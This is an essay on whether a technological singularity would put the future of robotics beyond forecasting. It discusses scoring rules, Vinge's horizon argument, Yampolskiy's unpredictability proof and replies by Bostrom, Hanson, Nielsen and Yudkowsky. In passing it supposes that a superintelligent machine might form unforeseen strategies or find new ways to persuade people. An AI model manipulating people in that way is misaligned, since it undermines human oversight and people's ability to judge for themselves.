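# Is the future of robotics unpredictable? How forecasters can treat claims of a technological singularity

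## Profound effects and unpredictability are different claims

A technological singularity is a supposed period in which machines more intelligent than people make technology advance so fast that earlier patterns no longer hold. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) cites two early examples of the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the term in a 1993 essay.

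Many of these accounts involve robots, meaning machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. A common conclusion is that robots will change so much that nobody can forecast their future. This combines a claim about how different the world will be with a claim about how much anyone can know beforehand. A person can accept either claim without the other, and the choice has practical consequences. A labour ministry that believes robots will matter enormously has a strong reason to study data about them, but it loses that reason if it also believes their future is unknowable.

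### What a forecast is, and how to score it

A forecast attaches a probability to an event, or a range to a quantity. One example is "There is a 30% chance that factories will install more than 700,000 industrial robots in 2030." Another is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true number. "Robots will take over the factory floor" is closer to prophecy, since it has no date, quantity or probability, so almost any outcome could count for or against it.

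A single outcome cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Scoring therefore needs many forecasts. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

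The score means little by itself, because some questions are much easier than others. It needs a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose the base rate is 30%. Someone who knows nothing else can answer "30%" to every question. If 30 events out of 100 then happen, this person loses 0.7² = 0.49 on each of those 30 questions and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the other 70, which averages out at 0.21. Forecasting skill measures the improvement on that:

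skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline score)

A forecaster who scores 0.15 on the same questions has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means that the forecaster did no better than the base rate, and a negative skill means that the forecaster did worse. A sceptic who answers "0%" to all 100 questions scores 0.30, for a skill of about −0.43, and someone who answers "50%" each time scores 0.25, for a skill of about −0.19.

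A forecaster can reach 0.15 with modest foresight. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the questions and 10% to the other 60. If 24 events happen in the first group and 6 in the second, the score is exactly 0.15. This forecaster was never close to certain, and 16 of the events given a 60% chance did not happen. The forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the events in each group happened as often as the stated probabilities implied. But the person who said "30%" throughout was also perfectly calibrated, so the skill here came from separating the likelier events from the less likely ones.

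If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Stating the honest belief makes the first term zero. The second term does not depend on the stated forecast, and even an ideal forecaster cannot reduce it. It is zero only for events that are certain to happen or certain not to. Uncertainty in the world and the forecaster's failure are thus separate quantities.

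### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

In its weakest sense, "unpredictable" means *not certain*. Almost everything people forecast is unpredictable in this sense. The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to this usage in a 1998 comment on Vinge's ideas. He pointed out that few predictions concern near-certainties such as tomorrow's sunrise, and that to predict something is to treat some possible futures as more probable than others. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be sure before the vote that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

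Nielsen's definition sets a low bar, since someone who answers "30%" to every question passes the test with no skill. It also doesn't specify how to divide up the futures, and their equal shares depend on that division. If the choices are that robots will or will not do most household cleaning by 2050, each gets 50%. If someone splits "will" into five cases according to the kind of robot, "will not" gets only one sixth. Where past data exist, a baseline taken from them avoids this difficulty and is harder to beat.

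That suggests a stricter meaning, *no better than a baseline*, where people make forecasts but score no better than the past average. Whether this is true depends on the quantity and on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Forecasts of a particular day's weather lose nearly all their advantage over the seasonal average after about two weeks. The seasonal average itself remains useful for much longer, and a farmer in Spain can rely on July being hotter than January. A forecaster who can't beat the baseline can therefore still use it as a forecast. Sandberg remarks that human experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. If that is right, a run of poor long-range forecasts about robots would be weak evidence that a singularity is coming, since we should expect poor forecasts either way.

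A different objection is that no probability can be justified. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937. His examples of matters without any calculable probability included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, which is close to the question of robots. The current term is deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on, or cannot justify, any probabilities.

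The standard reply to Knight and Keynes is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply odds. A factory owner who buys a robot with a ten-year life is betting that it will not be obsolete in two, even if the owner never names a figure. This is true, but another owner with the same information might act on very different odds, and neither could show that the other was mistaken. The dispute is about how much evidence supports a number, which is a matter of degree. Someone who cannot defend "20%" may still be able to defend "more than 5% and less than 60%", or "more likely in a warehouse than in a home".

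In its strongest sense, "unpredictable" means *unknowable in principle*, so no evidence or method available today would help forecasters. The horizon claim, that nothing useful can be forecast about the world after a singularity, is a claim of unpredictability in this sense.

An older use of the word "singularity" helps show how strong the horizon claim is. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which an imperceptible deviation decides what happens next. One of his examples was a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside. Maxwell wrote that prediction becomes impossible at a watershed between two valleys. An observer still knows that the rock will roll down into one of two known valleys, but not which one. The rock is therefore predictable in Nielsen's sense, since the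 observer gives most resting places on Earth a probability of practically zero. Maxwell's watershed is not enough to support the horizon claim, which holds that people cannot know even the possible outcomes.

These meanings of "unpredictable" require different evidence. A surprising election result shows that the outcome was not certain. Low forecasting scores over many questions show a lack of skill, and persistent disagreement among well-informed people is a sign of deep uncertainty. None of this evidence shows that anything is unknowable in principle.

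### Size of effect and spread of forecast

How much an event matters is a separate measurement from how wide a range an honest forecaster has to give. For a single quantity, the expected change is the distance from today's value to the middle of the forecast, and the spread is the width of the range around that middle. Either can be large or small regardless of the other, and there are real cases of all four combinations.

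The ageing of Japan had large effects, but the range of plausible outcomes was narrow. People aged 65 or over made up about 12% of the population in 1990 and nearly 29% in 2020, which affected pensions, hospitals and the supply of workers. Demographers could predict most of this change because everyone who would turn 65 in 2020 was already 35 in 1990. Births were harder to predict, so the share of old people was less certain than their number, but there was little doubt that the share would rise, or roughly by how much.

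A solar eclipse is an example of a small effect with a narrow spread. Astronomers knew decades ahead that a total eclipse would cross Greenland, Iceland and Spain on 12 August 2026, and it brought a few minutes of darkness.

Robots can be hard to predict without a singularity, even when their effects are small. In January 2004 NASA landed two rovers of the same design, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars. It planned for each to work for 90 Martian days, which was the mission's minimum rather than a best guess. Spirit last made contact in March 2010, and Opportunity kept working until June 2018. How long the rovers lasted mattered a great deal to planetary scientists and hardly at all to anyone else, yet a fair forecast in 2004 would have had to range from weeks to many years.

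Human-level artificial intelligence would have large effects, and the range of plausible arrival dates is wide. A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) wrote that nobody could know whether it would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, so we should give each possibility some non-trivial probability. Forecasters facing something close to deep uncertainty can do the same, using a wide range to express how little they know. The same contributor was much more confident that the step from human-level machines to superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field) would go much faster than the progress to human level. Whether or not that expectation is correct, it shows that uncertainty varies by question within the same era, so a forecaster can be vague about when an event will happen and fairly definite about what would follow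 it.

Large effects and wide forecast ranges tend to occur together because events that transform a society are often new, and new events have few precedents from which to take a base rate. The range is wide because precedents are lacking, not because the effect is large. Japan's ageing had large effects, but nearly all the information needed to forecast it was already in the census.

### What follows from a large effect

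Large effects make errors more expensive, but they can also make a vague forecast more useful. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss it prevents, multiplied by the size of that loss, exceeds $1 million. If the loss is $10 million, the probability has to exceed 10%. If the loss is $10 billion, it only has to exceed 0.01%. A forecast that the probability lies between 5% and 60% therefore doesn't show whether the precaution is worth buying against the smaller loss, but it does show that it is worth buying against the larger one. However, high stakes may also make decisions depend on very small probabilities, and Brier scores barely distinguish a good estimate of 0.01% from a bad one.

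Some old data also lose their relevance, though which data depends on what changes. If a new control program let robots handle unfamiliar objects without special programming, records of how many hours engineers spend setting up each robot would become nearly useless for forecasting. Records of how much energy a battery holds per kilogram, or how long a factory takes to build, would keep most of their value unless something changed those too. A forecaster therefore has to judge each data series separately, which is laborious, and some of the judgements will be wrong.

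A profound change can narrow the range of a forecast. While smallpox was still circulating, anyone forecasting the next year's deaths from it needed a wide range. Since the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, the forecast has been zero, with a very narrow range. Statisticians call this a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate at which a measured quantity grows or falls, and this one made smallpox deaths easier to predict.

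It also does not follow that people should give up forecasting and concentrate on being ready for anything. The science-policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz have argued for something like this. They say that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction, but rather knowledge, attention to the present, an ability to learn from experience, and institutions that can adapt in time. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that each of these relies in some way on accurate prediction. Learning from experience, for example, helps people prepare only if the lessons of the past will still apply, and assuming that they will is itself a prediction. Bostrom's reply seems right, but it does not show that preparation needs precise forecasts. Crow and Sarewitz could keep most of their advice by saying that it needs only rough ones.

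### Three claims inside one word

Writers use the word "singularity" for both profound effects and unpredictability, which makes the two claims hard to separate. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature, from accelerating change to infinite progress in a finite time, and warns that authors often conflate elements that are likely, but not certain, to occur together. He finds three main groups among the nine meanings and credits Bostrom with first noticing them in 1998.

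Bostrom called the three claims Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point advance so fast that a graph of its progress looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the human level will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that people living before the singularity cannot know what the world will be like after it. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is strong, because it means both that we know little about that world and that such knowledge is impossible in principle. To Bostrom, Vinge seemed to believe all three claims but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed.

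In one of the simplest models in Sandberg's survey, human intelligence stays constant at a level X while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, as a + bt, where t is time. The machines start far below X and seem to make no progress for a long time, then pass through the rather narrow human range and go beyond it. Superintelligence is true in this model, but Verticality is false because progress never speeds up. Unpredictability is also false, at least for the timing, because anyone who knew X, a and b could calculate the date of the crossing as (X − a)/b. Nobody knows those numbers, and it is doubtful that intelligence lies on a single line, but the model is coherent, which is enough to show that Superintelligence does not entail Verticality or Unpredictability.

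Other three-part definitions can hide this distinction. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, holds that all careful accounts combine acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. Eden uses discontinuity to mean a turning point in human history, and explains it by comparison with a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. But a turning point is a large effect, and being unable to see past it is a limit on knowledge. The agricultural revolution was a turning point whether or not anybody foresaw it. Eden's example of a dissenter, the physicist Eric Chaisson, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale this step need be no more important than earlier rises in complexity. His objection is about the step's importance and leaves open whether anyone could predict what comes after it.

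In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divides thinking about the singularity into three schools and observes that their core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to contradict one another. The conflict is easiest to see in forecasting. A writer who dates future machines by extending a smooth curve of accelerating progress assumes that the future is predictable for as long as the curve runs. That writer cannot trust the curve after the arrival of superhuman minds while also claiming that no prediction can reach past that point.

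In a 1997 mailing-list message headed *Re: Black Goo*, a contributor proposed keeping "singularity" for the immensely accelerated change itself, whether or not it was predictable, and calling the limit on prediction "the horizon". Another member had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. The contributor replied that, on this definition, whether a singularity happens depends on the observer, and it would not happen for someone who found a way to say something meaningful about what lay beyond.

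Verticality and Superintelligence are claims about what will happen, so a forecaster can give each a probability. Bostrom took both seriously in 1998 but still doubted Unpredictability. Anyone who holds that the future of robotics can't be forecast has to argue for Unpredictability directly, from the nature of minds greater than ours, as Vinge did.

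## The case that a singularity would put the future beyond prediction

### From Good to Vinge

The idea that machines might outthink people is older than Vinge's essay. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates Good's first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959. Turing's remark was about who would end up in control, while Good came closer to the question of what people could know.

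In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) used "ultraintelligent" to describe a machine that would set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines than people can. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

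Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His uncertainty was about how those later machines would work. But he expected people to build the first machine, probably in their own image, and to explain its behaviour partly through a theory of how groups of brain cells work together.

Vinge extended it to the whole of human affairs. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and said that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Writing partly as a novelist, he explained that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, wrote that writers who took technology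 seriously had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A novelist has to describe what people eat for breakfast and what the machines look like, but a forecaster can give a useful probability that factories will employ fewer people without specifying either.

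Vinge also compared the singularity to the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speed would, on this view, differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. The comparison concerns understanding as well as speed. Our ape ancestors could not have foreseen farming or spaceflight, even with more data, because they lacked the concepts to ask about them. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

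The analogy illustrates the size of the change better than the limits of knowledge. Apes and flatworms made no forecasts about their successors because they had no language, arithmetic or physics. People have all three, and it's an open question whether a superintelligence would be as far beyond their understanding as an opera singer is beyond a flatworm's.

### The argument in five steps

Vinge wrote essays rather than proofs, but his reasoning fits into five steps:

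1. Minds of human level produced every technological trend on record.
2. Technology will produce minds above that level.
3. Predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as that mind.
4. The smarter minds will drive every trend.
5. So every trend will change in ways that people cannot foresee, and past data will stop being a guide.

The price of a robot arm has fallen at a rate that depends on how quickly human engineers find savings and human managers place orders. According to the argument, if superintelligent machines took over design, manufacturing and purchasing, that rate would be no use for predicting future prices. Past trends in battery life, accident rates and the number of robots in hospitals would be no use either.

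The argument needs all of its first four steps to hold. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is still high enough to take seriously.

Step 1 assumes that a trend's shape depends on how capable the minds behind it are. Vinge (2005) complicated this assumption in a talk at a conference on accelerating change, where he remarked that humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If so, something more capable than any person has been producing the trends all along, and people have still managed to plot them. A defender can reply that humanity consists of human minds, so some person could follow each piece of its thinking. Step 1 then becomes the claim that each advance so far was intelligible to somebody, which is plausible but different from the original claim.

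Vinge based step 2, a forecast, on the steady improvement of computer hardware over decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to that schedule in a later talk. Using a trend to argue that trends will end is consistent, but a person who distrusts long extrapolations even in ordinary times has less reason to accept step 2. The forecast also assumes that machines can think and that enough computing power is within reach. Vinge mentioned a 1992 workshop where a minority suspected that single brain cells do far more computing than most researchers believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

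For step 4 Vinge relied on competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good reason to expect smarter minds to find work everywhere, but not to think that a lack of intelligence is what limits every trend, because some quantities depend on how fast concrete sets or how long it takes to dig a mine.

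The move to step 5 also depends on timing. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people might argue about when it began and ended, from a hard takeoff, which could take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Only a hard takeoff would break all the trends at nearly the same time. In a soft takeoff, some trends would change before others, and forecasters would have new data during the transition.

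The argument depends most on step 3, because only that step would make the future unforeseeable and not just different. The other steps imply only that a powerful new cause will act on everything, and forecasters deal with new causes regularly. They might predict, for example, that robot prices will fall ten times as fast, and they might be right.

### Does a forecaster have to be as smart as the machine?

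In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky calls the school of thought that rests on step 3 the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. He lists Vinge as its advocate. Its core claim is that people have been the smartest minds on Earth for a hundred thousand years, that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that you can't know what a superhuman intelligence would do unless you are at least as smart, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable". Someone can accept the core claim without accepting the strong one. Yudkowsky puts Good in a separate school, the Intelligence Explosion, whose claims are about feedback and speed and don't require the outcome to be unpredictable.

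The post's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play at its level. This argument is sound, though limited. A weak player who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves and so play as well as Deep Blue.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the same idea into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy adds that this holds even if the person knows the machine's final goals.

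The proof rules out a demanding kind of prediction, in which a person precisely and consistently predicts specific actions. It implies that the person will get at least one of the machine's decisions wrong, but not how many. For example, when a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it whether the player is a child or Deep Blue.

Someone with an identical copy of Deep Blue can also get around the wording by running the copy to predict its moves, without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the copy is then doing the predicting. He also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Forecasters can't do that with a machine that nobody has built.

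Yampolskiy says explicitly that, despite the proof, people may still do better than chance by statistical methods and may be able to predict outcomes. The developers of Deep Blue, and of the later game-playing program AlphaZero, did not know which moves their systems would choose, but they knew the systems would try to win. The proof therefore falls far short of establishing the horizon claim, which denies that any useful forecast is possible. Bostrom, Nielsen and others base their replies on this difference.

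Yampolskiy also proposes a measure, Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. Suppose an engineer thinks a machine is following one of four equally likely plans, and then learns which one it is. The surprise is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With 1,024 equally likely plans, it would be 10 bits. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and machine. If that is roughly right, prediction gets worse gradually as machines improve, rather than failing at a single point.

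The Event Horizon school has a better argument than the one from chess, where everyone knows the legal moves. In the wider world, a smarter mind may find moves that nobody has listed. Researchers quoted by Yampolskiy call this "strong cognitive uncontainability", meaning that the machine knows facts we don't and uses them to form strategies we would not have recognized in advance as successful. One reason to expect this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although both centuries' strategists were human. A tenth-century general who listed every way he could think of to lose a castle would have left out aerial bombing, and estimating the probabilities more carefully would not have added it to his list. This is much closer to the horizon claim than Maxwell's balanced rock is, because the forecaster doesn't know all the possible outcomes.

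Whether machines would surpass us in this way depends on the kind of superintelligence they have. Vinge called a mind that only runs faster than ours "weakly superhuman". People could follow its work if they had enough time, so it might speed up progress without making anything incomprehensible. A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ from ours in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years. Step 3 is convincing only for strong superhumanity, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

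Even so, Vinge guessed in the 1993 essay that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying speeds, some far beyond speech or writing, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. His statements of the horizon claim also vary in strength. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2005 talk, he described what lies beyond as only "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The second version is much easier to defend, and a forecaster who accepts it gives up only some precision.

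### Predicting an invention means making it

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper published it in 1957 in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories such as Marxism that claimed to have found the laws of historical development. As Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes it, the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An article in Mises Wire explains that someone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge.

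The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applied this to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

The same argument applies to robots. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 predicts that a company will invent a new kind of robot hand in 2041. If the forecast describes the joints, materials and control method fully enough for an engineer to build the hand, then the forecaster invented it in 2026. A forecaster can therefore predict a future invention only in less detail than an engineer would need to build it.

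But forecasters rarely want to predict an invention's design. They can forecast what it will do, as in "There is a 30% chance that by 2041 a shop will sell a robot hand that can thread a needle and costs less than $500." Popper's argument does not rule out such forecasts, and he allowed for them himself. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and objected only to forecasting history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

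A machine may also be fully described long before it is built. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never finished building it. Even someone who had his design would not have known when such machines would become common, because that depended on money, manufacturing and demand. Much of the uncertainty about robots is of this kind.

Popper and MacIntyre's argument can't establish the horizon claim by itself, because it applies equally to every period in which people have invented things. If it ruled out all useful forecasts for the years after a singularity, it would also have ruled them out for the years after 1957. A singularity would add speed. If machines did a century's worth of inventing in ten years, a forecast for the end of that decade would have to allow for as many unforeseen inventions as a hundred-year forecast does now. That would make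 forecasting much harder, though some hundred-year forecasts still have value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts part of this. It lists destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated among the challenges, and recommends preparing for them anyway.

The economist David Friedman defended a more pessimistic position in a 2018 essay for Cato Unbound, again without assuming a singularity. He recalled that shortly before AlphaGo became the strongest Go player in the world, experts had thought that a program able to beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away. Because programming can improve suddenly, he argued, the program needed for human-level AI might arrive next week, next century or never. He concluded that a confident prediction a century ahead on any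 major issue, apart from the orbits of asteroids, is worth "very nearly nothing". His examples are better evidence against confident predictions than against long-range prediction in general. The Go experts were too sure of a date and would have done better to give a wide range.

### Vinge's own doubts

Vinge did not treat step 2 as settled. In 1993 he wrote that maybe the singularity "won't happen at all", in which case hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. Signs of an approaching singularity would include the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. So he thought the horizon applied only to what came after the singularity. In 2010 he repeated that people knew no more than before about the world after a singularity, but called the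 run-up "a more tractable question".

In 2005 he concluded that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe. He offered a half-serious law that would prevent it: the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If hardware doubled in effectiveness every two years, each doubling would add only the same fixed amount to what software can do.

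Vinge's 2007 Long Now talk was entirely about futures of this kind. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to exploit powerful hardware, large automation projects fail spectacularly, demand for better chips disappears, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts are asking where the singularity is. He then sketched three longer-term paths. The first was a return to the Cold War's nuclear stand-off. The second was a golden age with a smaller population, a high standard of living everywhere, and much longer lives. In the third, the Wheel of Time, which he considered more plausible than the golden age, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers.

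Vinge argued that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, but that without one, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. His horizon claim therefore applies to only one possible future. He gave that future a high probability, but he also made forecasts for the others.

### Claims that the threshold has already passed

Some people in the AI industry now say that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" by saying that humanity is past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and the robot maker Tesla, posted on X that we have entered the singularity.

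Musk's post gave readers no way to test its claim. Altman's essay is more specific, and much of it conflicts with the horizon claim. He concedes that robots are not yet walking the streets. He expects systems that can work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that can do real-world tasks to arrive in 2027. He thinks people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also describes technological progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. In Yudkowsky's scheme, this view belongs to the school of Accelerating Change, whose strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves and is therefore predictable.

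Altman uses the term "event horizon" without the idea that nobody can see past it. Vinge's threshold was the creation of minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. Altman claims that the takeoff has started, but not that such minds exist. A forecaster who accepts everything in his essay still has no reason to stop forecasting robots, and can check Altman against the date he gives, 2027.

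## The case that much would stay predictable

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas from about a dozen researchers and writers, including Bostrom, Nielsen, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Several expected superintelligence, or accepted it for the sake of argument, but denied that it would make the future unpredictable.

Bostrom pointed out that if the horizon claim is right and nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then nobody can know which actions today would make that world better or worse. There would then be no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. This doesn't show that the claim is false, since an unwelcome conclusion can be true. But anyone who works on making superintelligence safe, or urges a government to delay it, is relying on some forecast of what would happen afterwards.

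Sandberg complained that people often end a conversation about the singularity by saying that nobody can predict anything beyond it, much as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson agreed, and added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the period after the singularity. This habit also protects the horizon claim from evidence, because people who accept the claim don't make the forecasts that could prove it wrong.

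### People and goldfish

Vinge had suggested that later minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this puts all creatures on a single ladder of intelligence and assumes that none of them can understand anything about those above. He thought the important difference was whether a mind can handle abstract ideas. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly about anything. Since people have abstract thought, language and several sciences of the mind, they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a mind that outperforms them.

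Another contributor made a similar point about computers. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, and a patient person with enough paper can follow the same steps. On this view, a superintelligence differs from a person roughly as a new computer differs from an old one. But a forecaster needs the answer before the event. If a machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, following one hour of its reasoning would take a person about 114 years. The case that people could understand a superintelligence's ideas is good, but the case that they could do so in time to predict its actions is weaker.

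Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind would make the future harder to see, but he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". If he is right, a forecaster's range for the number of robots in 2050 should be wider than the range for 2035. Forecasting skill should decline gradually the further ahead one looks, whereas a sharp horizon would make it drop to zero for every quantity at the same date.

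### What no machine can do

Nielsen proposed starting with what is impossible. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think no machine will ever send signals that fast. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future machines without knowing how those machines will work.

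Computer science provides limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge logic circuit given only a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no program for an ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently, so even a superintelligence could not write one that does, though it could write a better program than ours.

Nielsen conceded that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future political and economic institutions. A constraint can be certain and still rule out very little. For example, lifting a 20 kg box onto a shelf 2 metres up takes at least 20 × 9.8 × 2 = 392 joules, whatever the robot's design, but a phone battery holds about 50,000 joules, enough for more than a hundred such lifts.

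Yampolskiy reports a related argument that people understand some fields well enough to set bounds on what any agent could do in them. For example, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. People understand human psychology much less well, so a clever machine might find ways to persuade them that nobody has thought of. Forecasts about robots involve both kinds of knowledge, since forecasters can use mechanics to estimate how much a motor can lift but not to predict whether parents will let robots drive school buses.

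### Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky sided with Vinge in the 1998 exchange. He wrote that our ordinary assumptions would not hold after a singularity and rejected the question of what life would be like then. Ten years later, he gave one of the clearest accounts of how a weaker mind can predict a stronger one.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes an imagined game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. He isn't good enough at chess to tell the two players apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either. But he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. This is a real forecast because the game could end differently.

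The Elo rating system, which chess organizations use to rank players, puts a number on it. Each player has a rating calculated from past results. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, and a grandmaster needs to have reached 2500. A gap of 351 points gives Kasparov an expected score of about 0.88. The formula contains no information about chess moves, and someone who doesn't know the rules can use it.

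Yudkowsky's other example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict which way the driver will turn at any junction, but can confidently predict that the car will arrive. To do so, the passenger must know that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads, but needn't know the route or even where the trip starts.

Some processes without goals are also easier to predict in outline than in detail, including some that are computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells step by step. They found that the large-scale behaviour of some automata can be predicted even though the details can't be without running every step.

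These examples count against the claim that a forecaster must be as smart as the machine, but the chess and airport predictions depend on knowing what the stronger agent wants. If Kasparov is teaching a child and wants the game to last an hour, the Elo formula is a poor guide to the result. A passenger who has misunderstood the driver's destination will confidently predict the wrong one. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of past results, and forecasters may not know its goals.

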